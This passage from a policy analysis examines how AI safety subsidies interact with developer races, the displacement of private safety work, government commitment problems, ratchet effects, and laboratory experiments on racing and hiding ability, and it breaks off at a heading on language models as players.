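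In the model, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer, meaning the one that expects to lose less from a disaster. If the more cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up the difference. If the less cautious developer gets it, that developer is under less pressure to cut safety, and the cautious one gives up little safety in response. Jensen's working notes, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, report that this can hold even when the cautious developer is also better at producing safety.

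The advice can change if "cautious" means believing that safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, the better choice is to subsidize the one that thinks safety is hard. An official would therefore need to know why a developer is cautious as well as how cautious it is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. Giving each firm more resources always brings it sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect success to leave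 them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dividing the same resources among more firms also increases the risk, so a subsidy that kept weak developers in the race could do harm for that reason alone.

### Paying for safety instead of computing

Jensen's summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares a general compute subsidy with three alternatives. A government could subsidize only safety research, subsidize all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set safety level, or penalize developers that fall short of that level. All three improve safety more than the general subsidy, and certification and penalties can be much more effective than a safety-only subsidy, in both cost and results.

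Certification works better partly because it depends on how safe the developer will be after it receives the money, so a developer cannot qualify on its reputation and then spend the subsidy on speed. Penalties can appeal to developers, because each would know that its rivals would also be penalized for cutting corners. Both policies need an auditor who can measure safety separately from general ability.

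Even a safety subsidy that developers spend as intended may have a limited effect if they keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each spend 5% of their computing on safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Forcing every lab to raise that share to 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, which stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, lowers the chance to 4.1%. Much of the difference comes from Gan's assumption that five times as much safety computing speeds up learning by only about 62%. The scenario is illustrative, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the exact probabilities.

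### Safety work that replaces other safety work

A subsidy can also pay for work that someone else would have done. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, businesses that build on a provider's model can add their own safety training. Each business wants total safety work to reach the point where one more unit costs as much as the accidents it prevents, so if the provider does more, the business does less.

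For example, a business that wants 100 units of safety work and receives 60 from the provider adds 40. If a government subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the business adds only 20, and the total is still 100. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only once the provider supplies so much that businesses add nothing.

A subsidy to a provider's business customers raises total safety work as long as those customers are still adding their own. If accidents fall with the square root of safety work, a 25% subsidy raises the total by about 21% and cuts preventable accidents by about 9%. The provider does less safety work in response, because customers that can make a model safe cheaply will pay less for one that is already safe.

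Audits run into the same difficulty, because the businesses can cut back if an auditor forces the provider to do more. A minimum standard for the finished product has no effect unless it is stricter than what the businesses already choose. Larger fines for accidents raise total safety effort at no public cost but reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes one provider and perfect enforcement, and it considers only everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified advice, so it offers little evidence about catastrophic risk.

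Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak rule can reduce total safety. In their model, a general developer makes a system, a specialist then improves its safety, and the two share revenue that grows with the final safety level. In their main example, they split revenue equally and each adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the government requires the specialist to deliver a total of at least 0.49, the general developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the whole amount. Safety then falls to 0.49, the general developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

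Minimum standards for both companies have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to make that bargain without the rule, but neither could trust the other to keep it, so the rule acts as a commitment device between them. *Market Incentives* does not find the backfiring effect and attributes it to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition, so the effect may not be general.

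Publicly funded research outside the companies could also displace their own safety work. If a university team publishes a better way to stop models giving dangerous advice, a developer already working on the problem can drop its project and move the staff and computing to capability research. If the public work prevents embarrassing failures, it may also weaken the pressure on developers to do more.

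This argument is strongest for work that makes a product easier to sell and much weaker for research on controlling future systems far more capable than today's, which has little commercial value now. A public funder can limit displacement by funding that kind of research, as the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund tries to do.

### What an expected withdrawal would do

In most of these models, each developer chooses only once, and Jensen and colleagues leave multiple time periods to future work. None of the models includes a subsidy that developers expect to end. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the models, not results reported in the papers.

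Supply-chain models already include some anticipation, because the companies in them act in order. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the general developer cuts its safety work because it expects a rule to bind another company later. Announcing a subsidy for businesses that adapt AI models could similarly lead frontier developers to do less safety work before any business had received the money.

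Suppose a safety-only subsidy for every developer will end in a year. The leader has a performance of 3 and the follower has 1, so in Jensen and colleagues' contest the leader has a 75% chance of winning. The follower gains more from speed, because one more unit of performance would raise its chance by 15 percentage points and the leader's by only 5. The follower also has less to lose, because a disaster would eliminate its 25% chance of the prize, compared with the leader's 75%.

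Both developers have a reason to bring safety research forward while it is cheap, as a developer without rivals would. But moving chips and researchers to safety sets the follower back more in the race, so it would probably pull forward less real work and relabel more existing work as safety research. After the withdrawal, the leader would have finished safety research to draw on, while the follower would have to pay full price or cut corners on safety. If the follower cut corners and sped up, the leader would feel pressure to do the same. The leader would probably collect most of the subsidy, but most of the added danger from ending it would start with the follower. This danger would be smaller if only the winner of the race could cause a disaster.

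A large discount for a single developer would be especially hard to withdraw. Rivals that had dropped back because they could not compete would have a reason to start investing again once they learned the discount would end. The favoured developer would have a reason to use its last discounted computing on performance to protect its lead. Phasing out the discount could make matters worse, because it would pass through the middle range where a discount is more dangerous than none.

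Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race over time in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above it. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing no faster than the threshold.

In the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.6 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, mutual pacing is stable because neither firm gains by breaking away, though mutual racing is stable too. If safety slows to 30% of top speed, pacing is no longer stable, because the minimum disaster rate needed to sustain it, (1 − safety speed) × (2 − 1), rises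 from 0.5 to 0.7. Ending grants for outside safety research could therefore slow safety enough to start a race between developers that never received the grants.

The firms might start racing before the grants ended. Each firm paces because it expects its rival to race if it breaks away, and that threat no longer deters either firm once both are going to race anyway. If the firms could see each other's speed instantly, pacing could last until the final day. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a time, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that broke away shortly before the grants ended would not be caught until afterward. Its rival could foresee this and break away earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier date. Real companies may not reason that far ahead, but even the first step would weaken restraint in the final months.

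Advance notice could still be useful where public work has displaced private work. In the earlier example, a business that wants 100 units of safety work and receives 80 would have to raise its own contribution from 20 to 50 if the government cut its supply to 50. Hiring and training people for that takes time, so a sudden cut would leave a gap in safety work. With a year's warning, companies could fill some of that gap before the support ended.

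## Models of whether a government can keep to its schedule

A year's warning helps developers only if they believe the government will keep paying until the date it named. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why developers might doubt this even when the government is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the government chooses whatever policy looks best each year. By the time it sets next year's subsidy, companies have already made this year's investments, so it no longer has a reason to reward those investments. The companies foresee this and invest less. A policy is called time-inconsistent when it is the best one to promise but stops being the best one to carry out once others have acted on the promise.

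"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses patents as an example. Once a new product exists, the public would gain if anyone could make it, so a government choosing afresh each year would cancel the patent. Few people would invent if they expected this. In another example, the government is too generous. It would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they know the government will pay for levees once there are enough houses. Similarly, a government might stop paying for safety work it has already obtained, or it might feel forced to keep paying a safety subsidy beyond the announced end date because developers would otherwise close their safety teams.

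Kydland and Prescott also give a two-period version. Let π₂ be next year's policy and x₁ what companies do this year. A government that waits until next year to choose π₂ weighs only the effects from then on. A government that chooses π₂ now would also count

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (total effect of x₁ on social welfare)

and the two choices agree only if this product is zero. For a safety subsidy, the first factor is the extra safety work that developers do this year for each dollar they expect next year. The second is what that work is worth to the public. If either were zero, there would be little point in announcing a schedule at all. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that nobody has to be greedy for the problem to arise, since it appears even in a society of identical households.

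### Three reasons to break a promise

A government might stop paying because the developer has already built what the government wanted, because new evidence makes the subsidy look like a mistake, or because voters have elected a government with other priorities. *Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) traces investors' doubts about climate policy to the same three sources. Stopping may be the right decision when the evidence has changed, so making every promise unbreakable would be a mistake.

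Governments are most tempted to exploit investments that the owner cannot move. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, describe how this happens to utilities. Once a company has laid its cables, it will keep operating as long as its revenue covers its running costs. A government can therefore hold prices down to that level without seizing anything or losing the service. In 1999 the company Azurix paid almost $440m for the right to run a water system in the Province of Buenos Aires. By the company's account, the province then broke written commitments on prices and investment, and Azurix gave up within about two years.

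A government could reduce the value of a safety subsidy without changing the headline rate. It could narrow the definition of safety research, take longer to pay, or tell auditors to reject more claims.

Spiller and Tommasi expect the temptation to break a promise to be strongest when a government has a short horizon, needs little further investment from the industry, and faces few checks from courts or legislators. AI developers have some protection that utilities lack, because they can move chips and researchers to other work if the money stops, and the government would lose the safety work. Politicians also gain less from breaking the promise, because few voters would notice a cut to a safety credit, though for the same reason few would protest.

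This protection affects what developers choose to work on. Utilities that distrust the government favour projects that pay back quickly and equipment they could use elsewhere, even if quality suffers somewhat. A developer that doubted a subsidy would similarly favour safety work it could reuse in its products, the kind the market already rewards.

### A promise worth breaking

Suppose a developer could build a facility for safety testing. It would cost $100m and be worth $70m to the developer, and the government promises to pay $40m when it is finished. The developer gains $10m if the government pays and loses $30m if it defaults. If the developer puts the chance of default at *p*, it builds only if

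70 − 100 + 40 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 0

so it will accept a chance of default of at most 25%.

The facility brings the public a benefit of $60m, so the government gains $20m if it pays the promised subsidy and $60m if it doesn't. If the government will only ever want one facility, it defaults. The developer foresees this and doesn't build, so the government gets nothing. Both sides would have gained if the government could have committed to paying.

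A government that wants a new facility every year has more to lose by defaulting. Suppose that no developer will trust it again after a default, and let δ be the weight the government puts on next year relative to this year. If it always pays, it gains $20m every year, which is worth $20m ÷ (1 − δ) in total. If it defaults, it gains $60m once. It keeps paying only if δ is at least two thirds, which is the $40m subsidy divided by the $60m public benefit.

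A government cannot overcome developers' distrust simply by offering more money. A developer that sees a 50% chance of default would build only if promised $60m, and a government that paid that much would gain nothing from keeping its word.

The threshold also depends on how costly taxes are. If raising a dollar of tax does $1.20 of harm to the economy, the $40m subsidy costs $48m, and δ must be at least 0.8. In the main climate-policy models that Hirth reviews in *Time Inconsistency*, the government's temptation comes from a premium of this kind on public money. Hirth doubts that the premium exists and argues that the temptation would remain without it.

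Developers might also forgive a default. With δ at 0.9, a two-year boycott would cost the government about $34m in lost gains, less than the $40m it saved by defaulting. The boycott would have to last three years to deter a default.

The condition can fail if a change of government is likely. Suppose that the government may lose office before each payment is due, that its successor would cancel the subsidy, and that the current government cares only about what happens while it holds office. The weight it puts on next year is then δ × (1 − chance of losing office), and this must still be at least 0.67.

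| Chance of losing office before each payment | Government with δ = 0.9 | Government with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90, pays | 0.80, pays |
| 10% | 0.81, pays | 0.72, pays |
| 20% | 0.72, pays | 0.64, defaults |
| 30% | 0.63, defaults | 0.56, defaults |

A 20% chance that a hostile successor takes over would not by itself deter the developer, which can accept a risk of up to 25%. But that risk also makes the less patient government default even if it stays in office, so the developer has no chance of being paid.

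### Ways to bind a government

GSDRC, a research service that summarises evidence for policymakers, reports Brunner and colleagues' argument that investors believe a policy if the government expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. Commitment devices change that balance. In the example with one facility, default has to cost the government at least $40m. The device must also deter future governments, which did not make the promise, from defaulting.

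In the repeated game, the government keeps paying to protect its **reputation**. This incentive requires no law and ties up no money. It is strongest if a default would also alarm other companies that rely on public promises, such as chip manufacturers or vaccine makers. It is weak when the government expects to lose office, and it does little to restrain a successor that never wanted the programme. It is also weak if safety work matters most during a short period. In Gan's scenario the dangerous period lasts 18 months, which leaves a government little time to benefit from keeping its word.

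A promise written into statute is harder to break because legislators must vote openly to change it. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could pass rules on taxes and spending that take effect only after two years, which would rule out most surprises. GSDRC lists a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Lazarus to require an independent analysis of any amendment that weakens a climate law's goals.

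How firmly a statute binds a government depends on the constitution. Spiller and Tommasi note that American presidents seldom fully control the legislative process, so repeal is difficult. A British government normally controls Parliament and can change the law when it likes. When a law is hard to repeal, mistakes in it are just as hard to fix. A two-year delay would also let developers pull spending forward before a cut or postpone it before a rise, and two years is longer than Gan's whole dangerous period.

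A **contract** lets courts enforce the government's promise. If the government must pay $40m in damages for withholding $40m, it gains nothing by defaulting. Britain has used this method for utilities, whose licences the government cannot change on its own. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) finds that these commitments survive changes of regulators and officials because British courts traditionally uphold contracts, but only "so long as changes in government are not long-term".

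*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It finds that long-term investment does not happen without credible commitment, and that governments can achieve credibility even in unpromising conditions, though this may require inflexible rules. Inflexible rules would be especially harmful for AI safety, because the parties would have to define safety research years in advance. Developers could relabel other work to fit a loose definition, while a tight one could leave the government paying for methods that researchers have abandoned.

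**Delegation** gives the decision to someone with less reason to default. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) proposes an energy or carbon agency, drawing on the example of monetary policy. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* likens the person in charge to a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does and so resists creating it. An official who cared only about AI safety would see no benefit in saving the $40m and would pay it.

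The analogy with central banks is weaker for a subsidy, because a central bank can set interest rates without asking for a budget, whereas a safety agency that depended on an annual grant could promise only one year's money. Legislators can also reorganise an agency. Spiller and Tommasi point out that Britain's Labour government merged the gas and electricity regulators over the electricity regulator's objections. They think agencies are more likely to be truly independent where power is divided between branches of government. *Routes to credible climate commitment*, which compares the UK and Denmark, argues that the usual recipe of legislation plus delegation suits only some political systems. Another drawback of delegation is that an agency whose existence depends on a subsidy will be slow to admit that the subsidy has failed.

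**Grandfathering** lets a new government change course without breaking its predecessor's promises. If the new government thinks each facility brings a benefit of only $30m, less than the $40m subsidy, it can close the scheme to newcomers and keep paying for facilities that developers have already built. But grandfathering is itself a promise, so it needs a law or contract behind it. It also encourages developers to rush in before the scheme closes, and the government must keep paying on the old terms even if the research becomes outdated.

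**Money set aside in advance** removes most of what a government would gain by defaulting. The government could put the $40m in an account, and a trustee would release it once the facility passes inspection. Lazarus likewise recommends protecting money for climate policy from yearly decisions in Congress. At 4% interest, holding $40m for two years costs about $3m. The greater risk is that the fund will be the wrong size. A fund that looked generous in 2025 would be small a year later for a company whose computing costs had nearly quadrupled, as Anthropic's did.

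Paying early can remove the need for a promise. If the government pays the first $35m of construction bills as they arrive, the developer has to spend only another $65m to finish a facility worth $70m, so it has reason to finish. This also costs the government $5m less than the original offer. But the developer could break its word and use the half-built facility for something else, so the government needs a way to get its money back. Hirth describes research subsidies as a less time-inconsistent substitute for a carbon tax, presumably for a related reason, since the government pays while the research is happening instead of promising to keep a tax high for decades.

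A **sunset clause** shortens the promise, which should make it easier to keep, and gives each new government a date at which it can change policy without breaking its word. But a known end date gives the government less reason to protect its reputation. In the last year it has no future trust to protect, so it defaults. That removes the reason to keep the promise the year before, and so on back to the start. Restraint between racing developers would break down in the same way before a known end to public grants. Real governments have other reputations to protect, so the promise probably would not break down completely. Even so, the last years of a scheme like ARI's ten-year credit would need to be backed by a contract or a fund.

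Developers may also doubt that the subsidy will end. If safety teams would close without it, legislators face the same problem as a government that said it would not build flood defences, but now has houses on the flood plain. A developer that expects an extension has no reason to prepare for the end date, and its lack of preparation makes an extension more likely.

### The ratchet as a broken promise

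A government that always pays the subsidy can still disappoint developers by raising the standard they must meet to receive it. Martin Weitzman analysed this ratchet effect in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

Suppose a safety subsidy pays 25 cents for every dollar of spending above a target, and the target rises each year by a fraction λ of the amount by which the developer beat it. An extra dollar earns 25 cents now but raises later targets. With a discount rate of *r*, the developer is left with

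25 cents × *r* ÷ (*r* + λ)

At a 10% discount rate, that is 8.3 cents if λ is 0.2, 4.2 cents if it is 0.5, and 2.3 cents if it is 1. The last figure matches the ordinary rate for ARI's credit on increases, whose rules include a full ratchet.

A developer can at least calculate its losses under a written ratchet. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) shows that the ratchet effect also appears when a planner learns from a firm's performance but cannot commit to any procedure for revising the terms.

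For example, suppose a year's safety programme is worth $70m to a developer. It costs an ordinary developer $100m and an efficient one $80m, so they need subsidies of $30m and $10m. The government cannot tell them apart, so it offers each $30m in the first year. It cannot commit to keeping the subsidy at that level, and will cut it to $10m for any developer that reports a cost of $80m. The efficient developer can avoid the cut by relabelling $20m of other spending as safety work, so that it reports $100m and keeps a profit of $20m every year.

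If the subsidy runs for two years, the government would have to offer the efficient developer about $48m in the first year to make an honest report worthwhile. That is the $30m it could get anyway plus $18m to make up for the discounted profit it would lose in the second year. But an ordinary developer could then hide $20m of its costs, take the $48m, make a profit of $18m, and drop out when the subsidy fell. An offer high enough to attract the efficient developer would therefore attract the ordinary one too.

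Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reach this conclusion in a more general model, where no first-period scheme fully sorts firms by ability and many firms of different ability behave alike. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, extend the analysis to an employment relationship that can last indefinitely. If the employer and worker are both very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers every type the same contract and never learns which type it has. If the worker is likely to be productive, the employer drops the unproductive type at the start. A government in the employer's position in the first case would pay for safety work for years without learning what the work costs.

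If the government could promise to pay $30m every year whatever the accounts showed, the efficient developer would have no reason to pad them. The public would learn the true cost of safety work, but the government would pay the efficient developer $20m a year more than it needs.

The ratchet effect can also arise through regulation. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, considers it an advantage that practices developed with subsidies could make later mandates more effective and help define "reasonable care" in negligence law. A developer that expects this has a reason to hide how cheaply it can make a system safe, but one that could meet the new standard more cheaply than its rivals might welcome it.

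### Fixed schedules and flexible ones

Arbel also sees an advantage in adjusting the subsidy over time. Policymakers could limit support if AI development stalls, or increase it if progress continues at its current pace. There is a good case for this, since the right amount of safety research depends on how capable AI systems become, and nobody can forecast that ten years ahead. But developers would form expectations about the adjustments too.

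Suppose the credit is 25% today. Developers think there is an 80% chance that progress will continue and legislators will raise it to 40% next year, and a 20% chance that progress will stall and they will cut it to 10%. The expected rate is 34%, so a dollar spent next year earns a credit worth 31 cents today after discounting, compared with 25 cents for a dollar spent now. Developers would postpone any project that they could delay for less than 6 cents on the dollar. They would do so when they expected fast progress, which is when delay is most dangerous. They also know more than legislators about their own next models, so they would often see an increase coming first.

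Discretion also makes it easier to default for bad reasons. If nobody has defined a stall, a legislator who wants the money for something else can say that one has begun.

Kydland and Prescott studied a closely related case, in which a government adjusts an investment tax credit to keep the economy stable. In their simulations, the government estimates how companies invest and sets the credit that looks best. Companies then change how they invest, and the government estimates again. In one example, performance improved in the first two rounds but worsened after the third. The policy the process settled on did considerably worse than never changing the credit, by roughly the equivalent of missing every target by 10%. In another example, the economy's swings grew with each round.

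These simulations concern the business cycle and use illustrative numbers. Whenever the process settled down, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that responded to economic conditions and did better than deciding policy afresh each time, usually by a substantial amount. A government can therefore follow a rule and still respond to events.

A state-contingent rule for safety research would set in advance how the subsidy changes with circumstances. For example, the credit could be 25% in normal times, 40% once the best AI systems pass a named set of tests, and 10% after two years without measurable progress. Legislators could no longer present a budget cut as a response to a stall, and developers could estimate the probability of each rate.

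This rule still rewards waiting for the 40% rate. A government could reduce the reward by applying any increase to the remaining spending on projects already under way. For a project that spends evenly over four years, waiting a year for the higher rate would then gain 15 points on one year's spending rather than all four. The rule could also let the government cancel an unfinished project by repaying what the developer had spent. The government would then have little to gain by exploiting sunk investments, but it could still stop funding research that had proved useless.

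Someone must also decide whether models have passed the tests. *Automaticity and delegation* (2021) notes that policies tied to an index usually need an independent authority as well. That seems especially true here, because developers run many of the tests on their own models and choose when to release them. The tests may also become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing. The government would then have to amend the rule and persuade developers that it had done so honestly.

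The more developers trust a government's institutions, the more flexible its schedule can be. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, which draws on the five country studies, concludes that some countries can give regulators substantial discretion to respond to changing circumstances. A government with a poor record may need a rigid schedule for developers to believe it.

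### Caps that need no promise

A limit on the technology itself avoids many of these problems, because the government does not owe anyone money. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the developer learns which by scaling it up and by waiting. The developer is more willing to take risks than the public would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The government does not know how much the developer has learned or how strong its bias toward risk is.

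Under the "adaptive speed limit", the government works out how far it would scale the technology if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It forbids scaling beyond that point and neither taxes nor subsidizes the developer below it. The limit changes as the government learns more.

Their first theorem is that no scheme of taxes, payments or bans offers a better worst-case guarantee than the limit. The limit ensures a result at least as good as the one the government could achieve by steering the technology itself. If a developer that likes risk goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason for caution, and the public benefits from that caution too.

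The second theorem states that, with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme with this guarantee. A scheme is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Other schemes can fail to be time-consistent because the developer changes its behaviour to influence later rules, because the government learns enough to rule out the cases that justified its policy, or because the government loses the incentive to follow through as the technology advances. The speed limit is time-consistent because each period's cap is the one the government would choose in that period anyway.

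The theorem does not apply to safety subsidies because the developer in the model chooses only how far to scale the technology and does no safety work that a government could pay for. Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research in an extension, but the rate at which a dangerous technology becomes safe there depends on time and scale, not on spending. Unlike a cap, a subsidy creates a debt that the government might refuse to honour, because the developer spends money in return for a later payment.

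The government in the model also keeps the same preferences throughout. The speed limit removes the temptation to exploit past decisions and allows for new information, but a new government that worried less about catastrophe would set a higher limit. The model has only one developer and assumes that it cannot break the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it.

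A subsidy comes closest to this if the government buys safety work in small pieces and pays for each immediately, so that neither side owes the other much. That could work for individual tests, or for salaries where researchers are easy to reassign. It would not persuade a developer to start a long research programme that is worthwhile only if the funding continues.

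## Laboratory experiments on holding back, broken promises and racing

The models assume that a developer works out how this year's report will change next year's terms and acts accordingly. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason this way, because the experimenters know each participant's ability and can change the rules for one group at a time.

### Hiding ability

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, recruited 159 students in France to play a game about a food stand on a university campus. An owner rents the stand to a worker for a week for 15 units (100 units are worth €1). A talented worker earns 35 units that week by producing a lot, or 22.5 by producing little. The owner sees the output but not the talent, then sets the fee for the next two weeks at either 30 or 66. A talented worker earns 70 over those two weeks at the low fee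 and 34 at the high one. Two-thirds of the workers were ordinary, played by a computer that refused the high fee, so an owner who could not tell the types apart did better by charging the low fee.

A talented worker earns 69 units in total by showing their ability and then paying the high fee, or 92.5 by hiding it and paying the low fee. Talented workers held back in 4% of cases when the game ended after the first week and in 61% when it continued. Owners raised the fee 92.5% of the time after high output and 12% of the time after low output. At those rates, hiding ability earned about 88 units on average, while showing it earned about 72.

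The experimenters then added competition.

| Market | Talented workers who produced a lot in week one | Owners who chose the high fee after seeing this |
|---|---|---|
| One owner per worker | 38% | 92.5% |
| Two owners per worker | 100% | 30% |
| Two workers per owner | 88% | 94% |

When two owners were bidding, a worker who had shown talent still received at least one low-fee offer 97% of the time. When there were two workers per owner, owners almost always raised the fee after high output, but workers had little to gain from hiding their talent because the owner might hire the other worker next.

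If only one government pays, a developer that expects its reported safety work to set next year's subsidy terms resembles the worker with one owner. It would have less reason to hold back if several governments competed to host safety research. Competition between developers would help only where the funder can drop one of them, as it can with a grant but not with a tax credit, which goes to every company that qualifies.

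Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants do real work instead of choosing "high" or "low". They paid 229 people in Texas to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period and knew in advance how the experimenters would set the rate for the second.

| Rate in the second period | People | Average envelopes in the first period |
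|---|---|---|
| 20 cents, whatever happened | 42 | 34.6 |
| 10 cents for anyone who had made more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 |
| 10 cents for a whole group of seven if four or more had made more than 29 | 42 | 33.5 |
| The same group rule, after the group had talked for three minutes | 49 | 31.7 |
| 10 cents, whatever happened | 51 | 34.4 |

Under the individual rule, 36% of people stopped at exactly 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2% of those on the guaranteed rate. A typical worker who stopped at 29 gave up about $1.10 in the first period to protect about $4.50 in the second. People under this rule also made about 9% fewer envelopes in the second period than people whose rate the experimenters had halved regardless of output. Cardella and Depew attribute this to lost practice. A developer that actually did less safety work to protect its terms might lose expertise in the same way.

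Most of the holding back disappeared when participants were judged as a group, because each person could work at full speed and hope that others would slow down. A government could copy this by tying its terms to the whole industry's safety spending. This would probably work less well with three or four frontier developers than with seven strangers, since each developer would make up a large share of the total. Holding back also returned when participants could talk to each other. Cardella and Depew suggest that competition law would discourage companies from agreeing to hold back, but developers have legitimate reasons to discuss safety.

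The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest to an announced subsidy cut. People who knew that their rate would halve did not work faster beforehand, but they had little room to do so. Halving the rate hardly changed their output in the second period either (43.6 envelopes against 44.6), which suggests that most people were already working about as fast as they could. They also could not do the second period's envelopes early, whereas a developer can move a project or a cloud bill from one year to another.

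### Going back on the terms

The owners in the food-stand game faced much the same choice as a government that wants a safety facility only once. After a worker had shown what they could do, the owner lost nothing by taking advantage of that knowledge, and almost all owners did. They had promised nothing and met a new worker each round, so neither a contract nor a reputation restrained them. Owners refrained much more often when the worker could leave for a rival, which fits the earlier argument that developers are harder to exploit than utilities.

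People do not always exploit each other in such games. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), most able players revealed their ability immediately, and the other side often failed to use the information. Charness and colleagues, who describe the experiment, suspect that the game was too complicated and abstract for players to learn.

In the envelope experiment, the experimenters followed their announced rules exactly, and nobody had reason to doubt them. People on the guaranteed rate worked at full speed, while people under the individual rule held back. What a government promises therefore matters separately from whether it keeps the promise. Developers would have the same reason to hold back under a credit with a moving baseline, even if they trusted the government completely.

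Unenforceable agreements had some effect. In the groups that talked, 53% of people made 29 envelopes or fewer, compared with 29% in the silent groups. Participants worked behind screens and the experimenters counted in private, so nobody could find out who had broken an agreement. However, the participants talked face to face and wanted the same outcome, whereas a finance minister saves money by defaulting on a promise to a developer.

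None of these experiments lets the side that sets the terms make a promise and then varies whether a contract, a deposit or a reputation backs it, so they provide no estimate of how much each device would reassure a developer. The food-stand results suggest that an unrestrained government would default far more often than 25% of the time, the most that the developer in the default game could accept. They provide little evidence of how much a real government's restraints would lower that rate.

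### Racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when safety slows them down. They recruited participants online and paid them £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and 340 people completed the experiment. Each player ran a company racing against one other player's company. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, at 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

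The winner then risked losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

The high rate in the 90% group is less reckless than it looks. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round in a nine-round race is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. Playing Unsafe once earns about 99 units on average, while always playing Safe earns 59. A small shortcut that decides the race is very profitable, and this is presumably also true for a developer that could release a model slightly ahead of its rival.

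Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Their other results come from analyses they chose afterwards. The clearest is that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe. This association was about half as strong in the statistical model they had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed significance.

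The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, players in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. The result is only weak support for the prediction that the weaker developer would cut corners first when a subsidy ends.

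Players in this race saw each other's choices after every round, whereas developers see only what their rivals publish. If developers respond to rivals as these players did, a developer that under-reports its safety work to keep its baseline low could lead others to actually cut theirs, though nobody has tested this.

The race also had no known final round, so it cannot show whether restraint breaks down before an announced date, as Fudenberg and Koh's model implies it could.

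#### Language models as players

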